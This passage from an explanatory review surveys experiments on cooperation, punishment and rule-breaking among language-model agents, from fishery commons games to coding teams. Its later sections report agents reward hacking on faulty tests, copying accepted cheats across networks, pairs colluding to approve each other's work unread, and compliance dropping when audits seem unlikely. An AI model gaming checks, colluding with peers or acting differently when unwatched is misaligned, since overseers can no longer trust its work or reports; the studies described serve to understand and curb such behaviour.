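Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise found that defecting agents more often justified their choices by self-interest. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 and then 37.0, apparently because the agents punished more. At high effort they earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The comparison is weak because the high-effort version had only one run, but it suggests that more reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation and can lead to costly enforcement as well as free-riding.

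### How long shared fisheries last

In a commons game, agents take from a shared resource, and a free-rider is one that takes too much. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents fish from a lake, talk to each other and reflect on what happened. Smaller models in particular tend to overfish. Once the fish are gone, the agents cannot restore cooperation by changing their behaviour, whereas in a public goods game they could.

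In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in an extension of GovSim. Five agents fished for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to avoid starving. The remaining fish doubled between rounds, up to the lake's capacity. In some runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move resources or remove a member.

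When its capacity stayed at 100, the lake could supply 50 fish a round, well above the 35 the agents needed. In the other two versions, capacity shrank until the lake could no longer feed everyone. Each row covers 40 runs.

| Final capacity | Laws | Lasted 12 rounds with at least one survivor | Average rounds, all runs | Average rounds, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 72.5% | 10.0 | 4.6 |
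| 100 | Yes | 85.0% | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| 65 | No | 20.0% | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 65 | Yes | 22.5% | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| 56 | No | 20.0% | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 56 | Yes | 25.0% | 8.1 | 6.8 |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it, because every successful run lasted 12 rounds. Even with plenty of fish, more than a quarter of the communities without laws failed, after fewer than five rounds on average. When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of communities with laws survived without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of those without laws. That difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for multiple comparisons.

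When fish were scarce, removing a member could save the others. Agents often proposed such removals but seldom approved them. In a controlled test of one removal law, they approved it 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

Removal mainly reduced the number of agents to feed, so this is not direct evidence about punishing free-riders. It does suggest that agents may support a future sanction more readily than an immediate one against a known individual. In Rehm's game, the computer carried out every law that passed. If agents had to impose penalties themselves, the same reluctance might lead them to agree on a threat and then fail to carry it out.

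In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated a different fishery, in which agents could pay to punish one another, learn from successful peers and vote on a shared norm. Nobody told the agents how their payoffs worked. When fish regrew quickly, groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o agents typically lasted about 30 rounds, while groups of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often reached the 50-round limit. In tests that removed both learning from peers and voting, groups lasted about 16 rounds on average, compared with an average of about 21 across the tests.

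Those numbers reflect underfishing as well as overfishing, because a run also ended as soon as one agent starved. Some groups that began with altruistic norms starved because they caught too little.

Gupta and colleagues also switched off punishment after 15 rounds in populations of ten simple rule-based agents that copied whoever earned more. Cooperation then declined rapidly, and the fish ran out sooner than in populations that kept punishment. This is close to the test needed to see what happens when a deterrent fails, but the researchers used these agents to check the simulation and did not report the same test with language models.

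### Recalling the game or responding to its payoffs

Language models may recognise a famous game and reproduce what their training data contained about it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes a model's reply to a prompt about dividing $100 between a private account and a shared pot. The prompt describes only the rules, but the reply identifies a "Public Goods Game" and states that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. A model that can give this reply could also have learned that contributions usually decay and that punishment usually stops the decay.

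This is a serious problem for the run in *Bias Cascade*, where the model also correctly predicted the effect of punishment. Its agents may have been responding to one another, or acting out the expected result. In the second case, how fast cooperation collapsed could reflect the game's five-round length rather than the agents' reactions to one another.

Recalling human results can't explain why the Qwen agents' contributions rose. Teo proposes that models retrieve a typical response to a broad kind of game and stick to it. The largest Qwen model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one, as the theory of repeated games suggests. But it mostly ignored the announcement of the final round, which should matter at least as much to an agent that works out its incentives.

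To test whether models calculate their answers or recall them, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of familiar games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but here it gave the responder 40 points, so a responder who wants the most points should reject any offer below 40. Every model saw the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only one of the twelve models, the only reasoning model, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right threshold. Two moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction and three showed no consistent threshold.

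Details that should be irrelevant also affected some models. Reversing the order of two actions listed in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Most such changes had no detectable effect, but a sudden drop in cooperation could still come from a change in the prompt rather than from another agent's behavior.

These results bear on deterrence because an agent that does not follow its payoffs may not detect that a penalty has disappeared. An agent that calculates its payoffs correctly would detect the change and might start free-riding at once. Better reasoning could therefore make cooperation more dependent on effective punishment. This is still a conjecture because it rests partly on one small reasoning model in a bargaining game.

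### When people know that others may use AI

People can also contribute less when they know that others in their group might use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, had people play a single round in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Among participants who could not use AI themselves, those who knew that nobody in their group could use it gave 9.53 tokens on average, while those who knew that some of the others might consult it gave 7.39, about 22 per cent less.

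The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed, so people seem to have been about as willing as before to match generous groupmates. However, they felt more distant from groupmates who might use AI and thought that others would consider a lower contribution appropriate. The experiment had only one round, so it can't show whether cooperation would also fall faster. In the simple recursion for conditional cooperators, lower starting contributions take the same number of rounds to halve.

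Seeing what others do may affect cooperation more than suspicion does. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that in mixed groups of people and AI agents, cooperation depends on how members behave, not on whether they are human. The two findings are compatible if people rely on their image of AI only until they see some contributions. Atella-Suri and Kube also cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI assistance did not significantly change overall cooperation, even though unassisted players saw their assisted partners as more competitive.

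## Language-model agents that see a violation go unpunished

Unlike a basic Q-learner, an LLM agent can learn that a threat is empty by reading that someone else broke a rule and went unpunished. Most experiments on how agents respond to such reports use rules about purchasing or programming, not public goods games. After seeing a violation succeed, some models break the rule far more often, others hardly react, and a few have followed the rule every time.

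### News of a fine and news of an escape

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, ran the closest test so far of how agents behave when they learn that a violation went unpunished. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose among five suppliers. Their instructions mentioned an environmental regulation that covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so following the rule cost the company at least $2,400. Some agents also read that a peer had paid a fine, or that a peer had escaped an audit.

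News that a violator had been fined greatly increased compliance in some models. When the penalty was small and audits were unlikely, compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. News that a violation had gone unpunished had a smaller effect, lowering compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok.

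Part of the difference may arise because compliance that is already low has little room to fall. Grok's compliance could not have fallen by 28 points from 8 per cent, so its drop must come from settings where it had complied more often. Expectations may matter too. An agent with a Beta(1, 9) belief thinks the chance of punishment is 10 per cent. One fine raises that to 18 per cent, while one escape lowers it only to 9 per cent, because the agent already expected to escape. An escape would surprise a group that confidently expects punishment, so it could affect that group more than it affected these purchasing agents.

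Telling agents about a small fine often lowered compliance more than telling them that a violator had gone unpunished. The table shows compliance when the instructions described the regulation without using the word "requires".

| Model | No penalty mentioned | Small fine, audit unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 8% |
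| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 10% |

The fine was $2,400, equal to the saving, so even a certain audit would have left agents no worse off for violating. As with the day-care fine in Haifa, agents may have inferred from the weak penalty how little they had to lose. Even when the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, Gemini's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent with the small fine, then returned to 100 per cent with a large fine and a likely audit. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time under the same wording, with or without the small fine.

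Just asking an agent to double-check its choice often corrected these lapses. Many agents that had not complied switched to a certified supplier, while those that had complied usually kept their choice. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, did the reverse.

Each condition had only 25 trials, so a single percentage could easily be off by ten points. More importantly, every agent made its purchase alone, so the experiment shows how news of an unpunished violation changes one agent's decision, but not whether that decision would influence other agents.

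### Groups with and without an enforcer

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, used a public goods game. Groups of five agents played 20 rounds, and each agent had 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed returned 0.32 tokens to every agent (the marginal per capita return, or MPCR). In some versions, one agent was a manager who could spend up to ten tokens a round on punishment, each taking three from the target. An agent who keeps all 20 tokens gains 13.6 more than by contributing them, so the manager could deter one free-rider with five tokens and two with ten.

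In all-Grok 3 groups, agents contributed something in 16 per cent of decisions without a manager and 100 per cent with one. However, the agents with a manager could also talk to one another, and in a separate comparison talk alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent. Punishment may therefore have added little. The results were also unstable, with five trials of each version. Without talk or a manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents contributed in 96 per cent of decisions in one set of groups and 55.5 per cent in another.

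The mixed groups are better evidence of how free-riding spreads. Each contained agents from five of six model families, and with an elected manager they contributed in 99 to 100 per cent of decisions. Without one, the rate barely changed in the group that excluded Qwen Plus, the most persistent free-rider, but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the others. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two had drifted towards giving nothing by round 20.

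That decline could have happened without free-riding spreading to other agents. If two of five agents give nothing for half the game, the group's rate falls by 20 percentage points even if the other three never change. In another test without a manager, four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and one Qwen agent contributed in 99.5 per cent of decisions. But this measure counts any contribution above zero, so it could miss cooperators who gradually gave less.

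Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) note in *PAVE* that earlier studies of LLM societies did not examine whether compliance recovers after enforcement stops partway through. They used models from 2024 to simulate a town with traffic rules. Ordinary LLM agents who were late for a meeting copied jaywalkers 58 per cent of the time, and 42 per cent of the time the next day, when an officer stood nearby. Agents with an added step for judging whether a violation was justified almost never copied the jaywalkers.

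In another scenario, a fire gave those more careful agents a reason to ignore traffic signals. They did so 5 per cent of the time near an officer and 65 per cent of the time far from one. The next day, with the fire out, they broke the rules no more often than agents who had never met an officer. The officers' influence therefore seems to have been local and temporary. But neither group had much reason to break the rules that day, so the result doesn't show what agents would do if an officer left while the temptation remained.

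### One accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied violations that succeed while the rest of the group can see them. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid forbade the agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

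In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if not. Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. Seven per cent of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent cheated when their record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

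Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat produced most of the effect. The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna comes from a sentence telling agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while team agents who had an empty record and did not read it cheated in 4 of 68. Telling agents how weak the check is could therefore lead to the first violation, before any agent has seen a cheat succeed.

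Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. It evidently recognised that the test was faulty, so an inability to cheat is unlikely to explain why it didn't.

Seeing a cheat also affected later work, as long as the agent remembered it. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Agents whose first record had also been empty cheated on 32 per cent. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 per cent if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if its record had been empty.

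### Permission or method

An accepted cheat shows other agents both that the system tolerates cheating and how to cheat. Only the first effect has a clear counterpart in a public goods game, because everyone there already knows how to free-ride by keeping their tokens.

Vaid found evidence for both. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labelled it accepted than when it was labelled rejected or had no label. Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to recognise a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, a cheat labelled accepted scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one scored 0.35.

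Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. An example of working code also raised cheating among agents working alone, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Crediting the code to a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no further difference.

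Rejection was a weak deterrent because the automatic check also rejected honest code, so an agent that copied a rejected cheat did no worse than one that followed the rule. The nearest thing to visible punishment was a line in the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. It reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96 to 68 per cent.

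Cheating on a test differs from free-riding in other ways. It does not reduce a teammate's earnings, so other agents have no loss to avoid or avenge. The instructions forbade cheating but threatened no penalty, so when the first cheat succeeded, agents did not learn that a punishment they had expected would not come. Because no honest solution could pass, agents had to choose between obeying the rule and completing the task. Vaid's results are evidence about how quickly agents copy a tolerated violation, and only indirectly about how quickly a group stops contributing.

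Another experiment found much less copying. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of three agents similar programming tasks. A scripted fourth member either admitted to cheating, reported that it had left the faulty test failing, or stayed silent. Across seven models, the admission raised cheating only from 62.9 to 66.2 per cent, while the report of leaving the test failing lowered it to 55.7 per cent.

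| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 78% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average combines a large effect in DeepSeek with no effect in models that always or never cheated. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had cheated before their teammate said anything, and none of them read its message. The rules were also looser than Vaid's. They forbade changing the test file but did not explicitly forbid writing code just to pass the faulty test, which may be why so many agents cheated without encouragement.

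Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the three ordinary agents after the admission, though these agents seldom posted anything. Of the agents that cheated, 13.7 per cent called it normal practice after a teammate's admission, against 3.4 per cent when the teammate was silent. Some described cheating as the team's norm, though they had heard from only one member.

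### Spread through a network

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether a single violation could spread widely. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, which left 191 agents free to choose.

On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for agents with none. Cheating reached 34 per cent in networks with random links and 26 per cent in networks where neighbours formed clusters, but the experiment was too small to establish that this difference was real.

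Most of the first-round cheating cannot have come from copying the planted agent, because 11 per cent of the agents who were free to choose cheated, and its six neighbours made up only about 3 per cent. Vaid identifies seeing honest agents fail as another possible cause. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although they had seen no cheating. Honest agents can therefore start a breakdown unintentionally if others see them follow the rule and fail.

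Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. When the planted honest agents posted messages naming the faulty test and the rule, cheating after three rounds stood at 12 per cent instead of 30 per cent. In small teams with one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82 per cent of agents copying it after a warning, compared with 20 per cent for an unlabelled cheat.

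On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so this was not a recovery from earlier cheating. Judging by the counts, four of the 12 networks had the second problem from the start. The same model in the same kind of network can apparently reach 30 per cent cheating on one task and none on another.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a condition for whether a rare cheat spreads or dies out. Each agent sees $k$ examples of earlier work that passed the check. If $x_t$ is the share of those examples that are cheats, then while cheats are rare

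$$x_{t+1} \approx R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\theta}{u},$$

where $\theta$ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing one cheat among its examples, and $u$ is the chance that it solves the task honestly when it sees none. Cheating spreads if $R$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Suppose each agent sees five examples and cheats 5 per cent of the time when one of them is a cheat. If honest work passes half the time, $R$ is 0.5 and the share of cheats halves at each step. If honest work passes only a fifth of the time, $R$ is 1.25 and the share grows by a quarter. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but less honest work passes in the second, so the cheats are diluted less. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks the cheating often persisted, and in one model it grew.

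Models also ranked differently there. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in more than half of cases from one source, while GPT-5.5 almost never did so on its first attempt. But when its first attempt had failed and it could try again, GPT-5.5 cheated in roughly 15 to 25 per cent of cases. When another agent reviewed the code, fewer cheats got through, though reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. On this evidence, no company's models are reliably immune, and a test that stops after one attempt can miss cheating that appears only on later ones.

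### Rule-breaking that outlasts its reward

Once agents have agreed to ignore a rule, removing their reason to ignore it may not restore compliance. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner had done it, but the log was always too long to send. Agents earned points for judging correctly whether the work was right, so they could usually expect to score better by approving it anyway.

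Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both agents had approved each other's work twice without the logs, and saved 15 such pairs for each of three models. Pairs took an average of six rounds to reach that point with GPT-6-Luna, three with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and nearly seven with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono then ran several different continuations from each saved history, so that comparisons began from identical experience. The table shows how often both agents kept waiving the rule.

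| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, rewards continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learned that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each improper approval cost 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

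Pairs that had never earned rewards never colluded, so this is a clear case of hysteresis.

Even after the penalty, agents could gain points by breaking the rule together. An agent earned 10 points for correctly approving good work and another 10 when its partner correctly approved the agent's work. If both did good work and approved it, each kept 10 points after the penalty, compared with nothing if both refused. The result therefore doesn't show that punishment in general fails against established rule-breaking. The audit message took away no more points, yet it had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna. The explanation of the penalty seems to have affected that model more than the loss of points did.

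When rewards had stopped, replacing one agent ended the joint violation because the newcomer always refused. But the remaining agent kept approving work improperly in 56 to 99 per cent of its decisions, depending on the model. When rewards continued, collusion often returned, even if the newcomer ran on a different model. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, it returned faster than it developed between two new agents.

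Removing the cause worked best. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs and also planted faulty work, the colluding agents approved that work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had stopped following a rule they could not satisfy, but had not become careless about quality. It might be harder to restore compliance in a group that has given up on a rule it could follow.

A long record of obedience did not make agents' behavior comparably stable. Cahyono changed the rule for agents that had mostly been refusing, allowing them to approve based on a summary. In their first decisions under the new rule, 88 of 90 agents approved. Cooperation had not broken down, since the agents were following instructions, but the result suggests that a habit of compliance does little to slow a change in LLM agents' behavior once they believe the rule has changed.

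The study is limited to one kind of game and to pairs that began colluding fairly quickly, which may be the pairs most likely to keep colluding. In a small pilot with a different task, telling GPT-6-Luna that rewards had stopped nearly ended the collusion.

### What makes a lapse spread quickly

A shared record can spread cheating in one round as far as it would otherwise spread in several. In Vaid's small teams, an unlabelled record that included one cheater among six teammates led 76 per cent of gpt-5.6-luna agents to cheat on their next submission. In the silent networks, agents running the same model also saw six teammates' unlabelled code, but most had no cheater among those teammates at first, and cheating rose only from 11 to 30 per cent by the fourth round. If all 256 agents had read one common record, most might have cheated at the next step.

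Memory determines how long a violation influences an agent. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, Cahyono stopped the rewards and limited how much the agents could remember. The agents returned to the rule as the rewarded rounds dropped out of their memory. With their full history, both agents still waived the rule in 72 per cent of rounds six to ten. With only the last five rounds in memory, they both waived it in 24 per cent of the first five rounds and none of the next five. With only the last two, the rate was zero from the start.

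A long memory may also make cooperation harder to maintain. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that LLM agents intend to cooperate less when they can recall more rounds. The agents played four repeated dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game with an MPCR of 0.5, and saw between 0 and 80 previous rounds. A longer history may reduce cooperation because it keeps old defections in view. Erasing that history is not a safe general remedy, because agents would also forget which free-riders had been punished.

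**Teams of identical copies** tend to have more extreme outcomes than mixed teams. After seeing one cheat accepted, almost all the agents in a gpt-5.6-luna team would cheat and those in a Claude Opus 5.5 team would probably all refuse, while about half of an equal mixture would cheat. This resembles the belief and threshold models in which identical agents all switch at once. But copies do not always act alike. Only 58 per cent of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated in the same situation.

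No single tipping point applies to all populations of language-model agents. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how large a committed minority must be to change a naming convention among small open models. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent was enough to replace one name with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63 per cent. One convention was replaced without any committed minority, and no committed group of any size could restore it. The thresholds also differed between models. Centola and colleagues' figure for people, about 25 per cent, would have been a poor guide to any of these cases, none of which involved costly cooperation.

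**Visible enforcement** gives agents a reason to expect the next penalty, and they respond to it more consistently than to a general warning that someone is watching. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, news of one fine raised Grok's compliance by 84 points. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor was reading the team chat, but no auditor intervened. Cheating was only 3 to 8 points lower in those teams, though the warning covered the chat rather than the code. If agents discovered that nobody was reading, those that had relied on the warning might change their behaviour at once, while those that had learned to discount it would have little reason to.
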